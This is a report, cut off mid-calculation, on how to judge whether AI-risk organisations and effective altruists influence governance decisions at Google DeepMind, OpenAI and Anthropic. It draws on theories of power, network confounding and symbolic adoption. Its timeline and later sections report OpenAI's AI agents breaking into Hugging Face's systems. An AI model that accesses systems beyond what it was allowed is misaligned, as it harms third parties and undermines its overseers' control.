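# How to tell whether AI-risk organisations influence the governance of AI companies

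## The organisations, the companies and the decisions in question

Since about 2000, several organisations have worked on the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Some of their funders, staff and former members have also invested in, advised or taken jobs at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, chiefly Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the same years, those companies have set up ethics boards, trusts and safety policies of a kind these organisations favour. It is harder than it looks to tell whether these ties helped cause the companies to adopt such measures, though people with opposite politics have answered the question with great confidence.

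In this report, "the AI-risk network" means the funders, research groups, evaluators and advocacy groups, together with their members and alumni. The network is loosely organised, with no head office or membership list, and its parts were quarrelling in public before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### Who belongs to the network

The oldest of these organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, not to warn against one. In 2013 it took its present name and turned from public outreach to mathematical research on how such a system could be safe. Yudkowsky had started LessWrong,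 a discussion site that became a recruiting ground, in 2009. MIRI also had rich donors. The investor Peter Thiel matched gifts of up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, ran a similar appeal with another donor five years later. Tallinn also invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to human survival from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

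The network's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which rates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it changed its name, it said that Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion so far and that its own work on AI safety began in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The $4 billion also covers giving for malaria, farm animals and housing.

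A younger group of nonprofits examines AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR, which split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, measures how much a model can do without human help. Redwood Research works on keeping control of models that might act against their users' wishes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

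Many of these people belong to the effective altruism (EA) movement or came through it. The movement urges people to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and time. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. AI safety matters most to the movement's "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. But MIRI is nine years older than the movement, and the movement is about much more than AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, points out in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development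 has for years received much more money than AI.

These organisations disagree about more than details. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell and later head of Open Philanthropy, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Some groups now want a pause in AI development. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, noted that Open Philanthropy preferred to fund technical research, some of it at the AI companies. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many effective altruists, even among those who work on AI safety, do not share the view that AI will kill everyone. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, attacks the movement for having grown too close to the companies. AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Williams's essay, also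 published one by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

A claim of influence needs to include a named person or body, because "the effective altruists wanted it" is never specific enough about who wanted what.

### What the companies decide, and how the ties run

A governance decision is a company's choice about who oversees it or what rules bind it. Five kinds matter most.

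- An ethics board is a "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", in the definition of Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*. It may advise the directors, review the release of new models or hear whistleblowers.
- The choice of corporate form and directors settles who owns the company and who can dismiss its chief executive.
- A trust, such as Anthropic's, gives people without a financial stake in the company the right to choose some of its directors.
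- A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.
- An access agreement lets outside evaluators examine a model, or the company's own records, and report on them.

These boards differ in how far they can bind a company. Schuett and colleagues point out that an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything, though Meta's Oversight Board does make binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Google shut down its external advisory council one week after announcing it, amid objections to some of the members. At Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned when the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. A company can set up a board and carry on as before, so even if the network is responsible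 for a board's existence, it has had little influence until the board changes something.

A tie is a recorded link between a person or company and the network. Some ties are grants, such as the $30 million that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Others are investments, like Tallinn's, or memberships and advisory roles. Jobs are probably the most common kind, since many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. Training programmes help people move into such jobs. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* mentions one that admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. A few ties are personal. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei,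 whose brother Dario is its chief executive.

AI companies also fund organisations that work on AI risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has a fund for safety research. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

The main company decisions since 2014 are these:

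| Date | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google, DeepMind | Google buys DeepMind and agrees to set up an ethics board |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | The founders set the organisation up as a nonprofit |
| 2017 | OpenAI | Karnofsky joins the board in connection with Open Philanthropy's grant |
| March 2019 | OpenAI | The nonprofit creates a subsidiary that can pay investors a capped profit |
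| Spring 2019 | Google | The company announces an external advisory council on AI and dissolves it about a week later |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff found the company |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | The company publishes its first safety framework and describes its trust |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | The board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within a week |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The company publishes its first safety framework |
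| May 2024 | Google DeepMind and others | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; sixteen companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta | The company publishes its framework |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | The for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | The company brings in two outside groups, Redwood among them, after its AI agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models |

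Some of these entries have an obvious explanation that does not involve the network. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit form in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and that they feared Google's lead might grow into a monopoly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their first frameworks within eight months of one another, soon after ChatGPT made AI a subject for governments. These facts do not rule out the network's influence, but an account of that influence has to explain the decisions better than these alternatives do, or at least allow that they played a part.

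### From a LessWrong post to the Pentagon

People have suspected this kind of influence since the DeepMind sale, the first entry in that table. Soon after the sale, a short post on LessWrong suggested that Tallinn, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and others had used the deal to get the safety of advanced AI discussed at or near the top of Google. Readers were less sure, and one asked what would happen if Google ignored the new ethics board.

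Eleven years later, in November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Donald Trump's "AI czar", accused effective-altruist billionaires of manufacturing public distrust of AI with "propaganda money". He called them a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups and traced over $1 billion to a small circle of donors. He also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

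In Roytburg's report, Open Philanthropy replied that AI has "enormous potential" and poses "some unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

The polling gap is poor evidence for Sacks's claim, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants. Adelstein's answer was good at the time but is now dated, because by September 2026 a Politico poll had found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Donors may have contributed to that, as may the news, which by then included AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

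Sacks, whose underlying worry was competition with China, warned in January 2026 that the United States could lose the AI race through pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI that drew 173 million views. Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced systems. Within days the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, blamed calls for AI safety on a "deep-rooted ideology" that he found "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. A White House memo charged effective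 altruists with putting "shrimp over families", and *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration casting them as the enemy. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted Sacks, by then a former AI czar but still an adviser, as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

The administration's critics replied that all this was a distraction from growing public concern about AI. According to Forlini, opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much broader anxiety before it leads to legislation. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, called the attacks bad faith in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He said that the movement had been right about AI for some time, and argued that it was the administration that had lost touch with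 the public.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 tweets by keyword search and sorted the posts of dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, including the "doomer cult" and criticism of METR. Each line spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that accounts with links to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups did much of the posting, and concluded that the charge of a well-funded messaging campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. The links are worth knowing about, but the spike is weaker evidence of a campaign, since a post with 173 million views would draw a burst of hostile replies even without coordination, and Johnston also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties.

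Nearly all of this dispute is about what the public believes and what legislators do. Even if Sacks's charge were entirely correct, it would not help explain why Anthropic has a trust or why Google agreed to an ethics board.

### Who steers whom

People who argue about the network and the companies make three different claims, often together. Each could be true of some decisions and false of others.

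The network's opponents, and some of its supporters, believe that it steers the companies. Singer credits effective altruists with inspiring AI lab leaders to call for pacing. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher interviewed at an EA conference, told eNCA that without the pioneers of AI safety nobody would take the issue very seriously today. Agreement between the two sides does not settle the point, because both have a reason to overrate the movement's power. Opponents have more reason to attack a movement if it is powerful, and supporters have more reason to join it.

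Williams makes roughly the opposite claim, that the companies steer the network, and the money lends it some support. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic did so in November 2026. Stan infers that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. That would give evaluators a motive to go easy on the companies, but it does not show that any evaluator has done so.

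The last claim is that the organisations and the companies merely share beliefs. People who worry about AI take jobs at AI companies, found them, give to MIRI and write safety policies, all for the same reason. Ties and decisions then occur together without one causing the other, which is known as selection. Even hostile accounts contain some evidence for this. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleges that an organised media strategy lay behind Coxon's resignation, and argues that Coxon had joined the movement before working at either OpenAI or Anthropic. Goertzel was himself once director of research at the Singularity Institute, which is another sign of how little the network agrees. If he is right about when Coxon joined the movement, Coxon held his beliefs before he took the jobs.

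Calling a company an effective altruist organisation does not settle which claim is true of it. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", while Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. There is a record of a 2011 phone call in which Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed MIRI's work with Dario Amodei on the line, ten years before Anthropic existed. The call could reflect selection, since Amodei was evidently already interested, or early influence on him before there was a company to govern. Such influence would leave no trace in the company's own records.

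## What counts as soft influence

A person or organisation influences a decision by changing how likely it is, what it contains or when it happens. The influence is soft if it works without formal control (a legal right to decide or veto), bribery or threats. The 2011 phone call could count as soft influence on Anthropic, but only if something Karnofsky or Tallinn said on it changed what Dario Amodei later did. They need not have intended the change, and it need not have been for the better.

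### The difference an act makes

Political scientists have long defined power by a similar comparison. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but nobody would conclude that Dahl has power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn left where it normally goes straight does have power, because the drivers "would not otherwise" have turned.

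Dahl put this as a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not. A's power over B in that matter is

M = p₁ − p₂

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance when the president stays silent, then M is the difference, 0.3. If the two chances are equal, the president has no power in this case. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son goes swimming because of the request.

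Dahl wanted to avoid the question of whether power is a kind of cause, but that is hard to do with companies. If presidents appeal on television only when the Senate is already leaning their way, the probability of a favourable vote will be higher with an appeal (p₁) than without one (p₂), even if the appeals sway nobody. In another of Dahl's examples, a threat to fail a student raises the chance that he reads a book from 1% to 99%. Dahl assumes there that nothing else relevant has changed, but at an AI company something else nearly always has. The two probabilities therefore have to describe the same company at the same moment, with the act and without it, and nobody can observe both.

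The measure is about whether B acts at all, but it can also cover timing. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 60% chance of publishing a safety framework within a year if an outside group argues for one and a 30% chance if nobody does, but a 90% chance of publishing within three years either way. M is then 0.3 at one year and zero at three. Someone who checks after three years whether the company has a framework will wrongly conclude that the group made no difference. Influence on content requires a separate comparison, because a company may have been certain to publish something, and the group may still be the reason that the document names a threshold for help with biological weapons.

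Dahl also required that A's act come before B's response and that there be some connection between them. Both conditions are easy to check, and they rule out many claims early.

### Agendas, preferences and experts

Some of the most important choices at a company may never reach a vote. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that researchers looked for power only where people made decisions, and so missed the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues, which they called nondecision-making. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, replied that the idea was suggestive but not useful for analysis, partly because it did not separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. Debnam has a point, because anyone can allege that a proposal was kept off the agenda if nobody has to produce the proposal. A nondecision is worth counting when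 a record shows what someone proposed and who set it aside.

Steven Lukes, a political theorist, went further and argued that power can shape what people want, so that no conflict arises and nothing has to be kept off the agenda. If the AI-risk network has changed how a generation of researchers thinks about catastrophe, its largest effect on the companies would be of this kind. The researchers would rightly say that their views were their own. It is hard to tell such a consensus from one that would have formed without the network.

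In international relations, Joseph Nye used the term "soft power" for a country's ability to get what it wants by attraction rather than coercion or payment. Soft influence is broader, since it includes the effects of grants.

The closest term for parts of the network is "epistemic community", which Haas (1992) defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. These experts gain influence when officials face a technical problem they do not understand, such as damage to the ozone layer, and ask them for advice. The experts explain the problem, suggest where the officials' interests lie and propose policies. Some then take posts in government, and their outlook becomes part of how the institution works.

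The AI-risk network as a whole does not fit this description, because its members disagree about both the danger and the remedy, but the groups that test models for dangerous abilities fit better. Haas also notes that in G. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts could agree only in areas away from political disputes. A similar limit probably applies in companies, so we would expect evaluators to have more say over how a company tests a model than over whether it sells it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, noted that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists, and at single cases. A single case can show how experts changed a decision, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

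The "soft" part of the definition comes mostly from Bachrach and Baratz, who held that one person influences another by changing the other's course of action without a tacit or open threat of severe deprivation. This report also counts persuasion by good reasons, which they called "authority" instead. They concluded that Marx did not influence Lenin, because Lenin shared Marx's values. This is an odd result for a report that aims to explain why something happened. If Lenin would have acted differently had Marx never written, then Marx influenced Lenin. Likewise, a researcher who convinces a chief executive with a sound argument has influenced the company.

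### Six pathways and the traces they leave

Persuasion changes what a decision-maker believes or cares about. The best evidence of it is a series of dated statements. For example, a decision-maker might state one view in March, read a memo in April, and in May state a different view and give the memo's reasons for it. Dahl remarked that one could learn a great deal about who was running the Soviet Union from a full record of when each Soviet leader took a position on each issue.

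Companies have reason to distrust advocates, who may exaggerate. *Unlikely Partnerships* (Boleslavsky, Chatterji and Lewis, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show how a firm can still use their advice. It opens with the example of FedEx, which worked on its hybrid trucks with the Environmental Defense Fund, a persistent critic of corporations. The advocate in the model is well informed, charges nothing and favours spending more than the firm needs to. When the advocate recommends a small investment, the firm accepts at once, because the advice runs against the advocate's known bias. When the advocate recommends a large one, the firm's staff or a paid consultant checks it. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that anyone looking for signs of influence should find an internal review after a successful request for costly safeguards, while a request for cheap ones may have left only an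 email.

When an organisation places or recommends someone for a job at an AI company, reference letters, shortlists and messages can provide evidence of its role in the hiring. To show influence on governance, there must also be evidence that the new employee decided something differently from whoever would otherwise have got the job. Influence through a long chain of such steps can be real but weak, because the effect of each step is multiplied by the next. Suppose a recommendation raises a candidate's chance of being hired from 20% to 50%, and this candidate would make an ethics board 40 percentage points more likely than the runner-up would. The recommendation has then made the board 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points, more likely.

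Funding matters most where the recipient would struggle to replace it. Grant agreements, budgets and renewal dates show how much the recipient depended on the funder. A change in the recipient's behaviour after the money ends or a second funder appears is better evidence. The recipient's motives are hard to establish. Bachrach and Baratz describe a young man who always obeys his rich uncle, perhaps because he admires wealth and perhaps because he fears losing his inheritance, and they doubt that even he could say which. If there were a tacit threat, they would call this power, not influence. A workable test is whether the funder conveyed a threat, even by a hint. If the recipient merely worries about next year's grant, the influence is soft.

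A template saves a company the work of drafting. Templates leave clearer traces than other kinds of soft influence, such as shared wording, the same unusual categories in the same order, or a mistake that appears in both documents. Dates show which document came first, but both may have drawn on an earlier source.

Reputation can influence a company that wants to look responsible to people whose opinion it values, such as researchers it hopes to hire. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a Southern town under a court order to desegregate, where some white residents think the order is wrong but comply because they worry about their standing in the community. Boleslavsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which firms responded to ratings of their social conduct. At an AI company, evidence of this influence could include recruiters' reports, letters from staff, and plans for whom to brief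 before an announcement.

Sometimes a company changes a plan because it expects the network to object, and nobody outside the company hears of it. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) describes a similar problem in politics, where a corporation's credible threat to fund a politician's challenger can make the politician comply without any payment that would appear in the data. Such a threat would not be soft influence, but a company's own guess that critics will be angry can have the same effect and is just as hard to see from outside. The evidence, if any survives, is in drafts and internal notes about likely reactions. The company may also guess wrong and concede something that nobody wanted.

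### Access, presence, agreement and credit

Much of what people offer as proof of influence shows only access, which is the chance to be heard, or presence, which is having someone in the room. These supply the connection that Dahl required, but they don't show that anyone acted differently.

The same goes for effort. Documents that list ways to influence companies or politics are good evidence that somebody meant to have influence, but they don't show whether the effort worked. For example, the *Corporate governance* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists a post called "15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies". The tobacco company Philip Morris once drew up an "Influence Wheel" of ways to affect politics, which Bombardini and Trebbi reproduce from trial records.

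Agreement is the easiest of these to mistake for influence. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a sentry who points a gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. The man halts, but if he is a trained soldier who would have obeyed an unarmed sentry just as promptly, the gun made no difference. Lukes and Haglund, in *Power and Luck*, discuss the suggestion that people who get what they want without trying are lucky rather than powerful. An organisation is lucky in this sense if a company adopts the policy the organisation wanted, but for commercial reasons. It can also make its record look good by asking only for what it expects to get, as a president can by sending Congress only bills that most members already like.

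Credit often goes to the wrong person. Dahl describes a corporation whose president announces every new policy and is obeyed at once. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had suggested each policy to the president. A press release that thanks an outside group may be accurate or just a courtesy.

### Four hard cases

Persuading a founder years before the company exists counts as soft influence. Dahl requires the act to come before the response but sets no maximum gap. The founder may later use formal control to create a trust, but the influence was still soft because the persuader had no such control. A long gap does make the influence harder to prove, because the founder will have read and heard many other things in the meantime, and may have held the belief all along, which would be selection rather than persuasion.

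An alumnus who no longer shares the network's views does not count as evidence of soft influence merely for having once belonged, because a past job is a tie that may have had no effect on the company. The alumnus does count if something they took from the network, such as a method for testing models, changed a later decision. An effect the network did not want also counts, for example if someone who found its members dogmatic keeps them away from the company.

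When a grant buys a board seat, as the 2017 grant to OpenAI may have done, the different kinds of influence have to be separated. If the company would not have offered the seat without the money, the grant influenced the choice of directors. That influence was soft provided the money went openly to the organisation rather than personally to someone who made the decision. Whatever the director then achieves by voting is formal control. Most of what directors do falls between soft influence and formal control. For example, a director uses soft influence when persuading four colleagues who could easily have won the vote.

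The last case is a company that copies an organisation's template without ever meeting the people who wrote it. This counts as influence too, because the document connects the two and Dahl's measure does not depend on intent. If the company was going to publish a framework that month anyway, the organisation influenced what the framework said but not whether it was published. If the company copied from a competitor that had copied the template, the organisation's influence is indirect and shared with the competitor.

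### From announcement to conduct

Even a well-proved claim of influence may concern any of three outcomes: that a body or policy exists, what powers it has, or what the company then does. An announcement is enough to show that it exists. Its powers can be found in the charter, the budget, and the rules on who appoints members and what information they can demand. The company's conduct is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence is a case where it acted against its own wishes, for example by holding back a release. A board that has never rejected a proposal may still have influence, since the company may be bringing it only proposals that will pass.

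Symbolic adoption means setting up a body or policy that does not change what the company does. The classic evidence comes from executive pay. In the 1980s investors wanted chief executives' pay to depend on long-term results, and many companies announced plans to award shares or cash to managers who met targets over several years. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied 408 large and medium-sized American companies using data from 1982 to 1992. They counted 197 new plans in the companies' statements to shareholders and found no awards under 102 of them, either at the start or in later years.

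The companies' share prices did better than expected anyway. Westphal and Zajac compared each company's share price over the two days around the mailing of the statement with the price expected from similar shares. The gain was 1.85% for companies that used their plans and 2.13% for those that did not. How a company justified its plan made more difference than whether it used it. Among companies with unused plans, those that justified the plan as serving shareholders' interests gained 2.83%, and the rest gained 1.37%.

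The empty plans also seem to have reduced investor pressure on companies. Investors at the time wanted companies to stop letting one person be both chief executive and chair of the board. In the three years after a company adopted a plan that it did not use, its odds of separating the two jobs were a little under half those of a company with no plan (the coefficient is −0.825, and e^−0.825 ≈ 0.44). The study was observational, so the empty plan may not be the cause. A chief executive who dislikes oversight might both leave the plan empty and stay on as chair. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for how much control the board had beforehand, but they could not adjust for the chief executive's temperament. The finding still matters for anyone who wants to credit the network with an ethics board, because a group that talks a company into a weak board may have made a strong one less likely. The group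 would then have helped create the board but made the company's conduct worse.

Empty promises are more common at some companies than at others. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied 412 companies' plans to buy back their own shares, which a company can announce without buying any. In an average year with a plan in force, companies bought 9% of the shares that the plan still allowed. They bought less where the chief executive was powerful relative to the board, and less where board members also sat on the boards of companies that had left their own plans unused. Ties between companies may therefore spread the knowledge that a company can announce a policy and ignore it. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that the first companies to adopt these pay plans were more likely to intend to use them, while later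 adopters may have wanted legitimacy. If safety frameworks follow the same pattern, the companies that committed to them at or after the Seoul summit deserve a closer look, though pay plans and AI policies are different enough that this is only a guess.

Disclosure appears to make companies more likely to do what they announce. From January 2004, American regulators required companies to report each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, tracked the 365 buyback programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the market could explain the result, but disclosure is a plausible cause because investors could now see which companies had bought nothing. For a safety framework, the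 equivalent of a share purchase is running a test on schedule or delaying a release because of the result, and outsiders can count these actions only if someone discloses them.

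## Why ties alone do not show influence

Outsiders seldom learn why a company delayed a release, but they can easily find out who paid whom and who used to work where, because charities publish their grants and people post their work histories. The most common evidence of influence is therefore a map that connects donors, nonprofits and AI companies by money and jobs. Several such maps appeared in the autumn of 2026. Most of the links in them have sources and are probably right, but people draw conclusions that the links cannot support.

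### What the maps found

Weiss-Blatt's map, the one Sacks relied on, is mainly about money. According to Fortune (2025), the donors it showed included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022). The total then was over $1 billion, and in October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put it at nearly $3 billion. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put the total at $5.9 billion spent and another $37.8 billion pledged, according to a New York Post story quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

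These totals can't all measure the same thing. Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion to all causes by November 2025, so a figure of $5.9 billion must either include many other donors or count money that has little to do with AI. Anyone who uses such a total needs to know which recipients it leaves out and how much of it is projected or promised. A grant that someone may make in 2030 can't have caused a company to adopt a policy in 2023, though the hope of future money can influence people.

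Even a correct total is of little use for understanding a particular company. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI would be 1% of a $3 billion total, but it matters more to OpenAI's governance than most of the remaining money.

Other maps trace people's connections. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow the automated development of AI. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the Stanford Review, Wang (2026) treats the letter as part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists and traces the connections of two nonprofits that helped organise it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, has had an account on the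 EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and was a director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, donated to a political action committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic.

Wang establishes that people with long-standing ties to the movement helped to organise the letter. But none of these ties shows premeditation. A plan or draft from before the break-in became public would be evidence of that. Some of the ties are also very weak. Bankman-Fried's fund stopped making grants when FTX collapsed in November 2022, so its money reached Longview more than a year before Hedley became a director there. Adler's connection to Anthropic runs through two other organisations. The organisers' careers also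 do little to explain why 1,300 other people signed.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The forum had published conditions for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside AI companies, including that they be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman graphed the links between the forum's members, AI companies and effective-altruist charities, with sources that readers can check. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman says that the graph is not exhaustive and that AI did much of the work on it, and asks readers to report mistakes.

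Billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. This broad pattern does not depend on any one link. Bak-Coleman's claim that the charities "spool up" the evaluators goes further than these ties support, because a grant does not show that the donor created the organisation or tells it what to find. The essay's more modest main claim is that the public has reason to doubt the evaluators' independence whether or not anyone has influenced them.

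The most widely seen map was probably one by the blogger Kevin Bass, which had nearly six million views on X within about a day, according to *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has long scoffed at predictions of doom, helped to spread it. Bass followed Anthropic's money and argued that one circle of people both raises the alarm about AI and receives the budgets and authority that the alarm creates. Even if he is right, the same is true of epidemiologists, who warn of epidemics and then receive money to study them. Benefiting from an alarm gives people a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

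A tie does not show which side influences the other, so the same tie can support nearly opposite accounts. Wang's investigation and Bak-Coleman's essay both discuss Hedley's career. Wang uses it as part of the evidence that effective altruists are organising to slow the AI companies down. Bak-Coleman notes that Hedley once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and uses this as evidence that the supposed watchdogs are close to the industry.

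### Other reasons for a tie and a decision to go together

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) begins with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose Ian jumps after Joey. Perhaps Joey's example inspired him. But they may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, because they met in a club for thrill-seekers, or because they share a love of roller coasters that comes from the same taste for danger. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. In each case, an observer sees Joey jump and then Ian. But holding Joey back would have stopped Ian from jumping only if Joey's example inspired him.

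The friends who share a taste for danger are a case of selection, which network statisticians call homophily. Selection is probably common around AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a decade of donations, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, had created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. That may well be influence, but people who apply for training in AI safety usually worry about AI already, and some of them would have found jobs at the companies without help. When a programme reports that over 80% of its alumni work in the field, the useful comparison is with similar applicants who were narrowly rejected, and the share of them who work in it anyway.

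An alarming event can prompt people with ties to each other to act at the same time, even if neither influenced the other. Two days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in Congress, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Wang points out that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among contributors to Obernolte's. But Lieu's press release cited the break-in, which would have given a legislator with no such donations a reason to act. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to count the legislators who took Anthropic's money and proposed no bill, and those who took none and proposed one. Similarly, when ChatGPT or a break-in alarms everybody at once, a company may write a safety policy in the same month that its contacts in the network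 call for one.

There are two further possibilities: the companies may be influencing the network, or the tie may be a coincidence.

### Why more data of the same kind would not help

Shalizi and Thomas proved that if people form ties on the basis of something the researcher can't observe, even a record of every tie and every policy can't, in general, show whether companies follow the organisations to which they have ties.

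A party's past behaviour is a clue to its hidden traits. Because similar parties form ties, those traits are a clue to the traits of any party tied to it. The second party's traits help to determine what it does next. The first party's past behaviour therefore predicts the second's later behaviour, even if neither influences the other.

Some invented numbers show how strong this can be. Suppose that half of all organisations are worried about catastrophe and half are not, and that ties form only between organisations of the same type. A worried organisation adopts a certain policy with probability 0.8, and an unworried one with probability 0.2. If an organisation has adopted the policy, there is an 80% chance that it is worried, and so an 80% chance that its partner is worried too. The partner will then adopt the policy with probability

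0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

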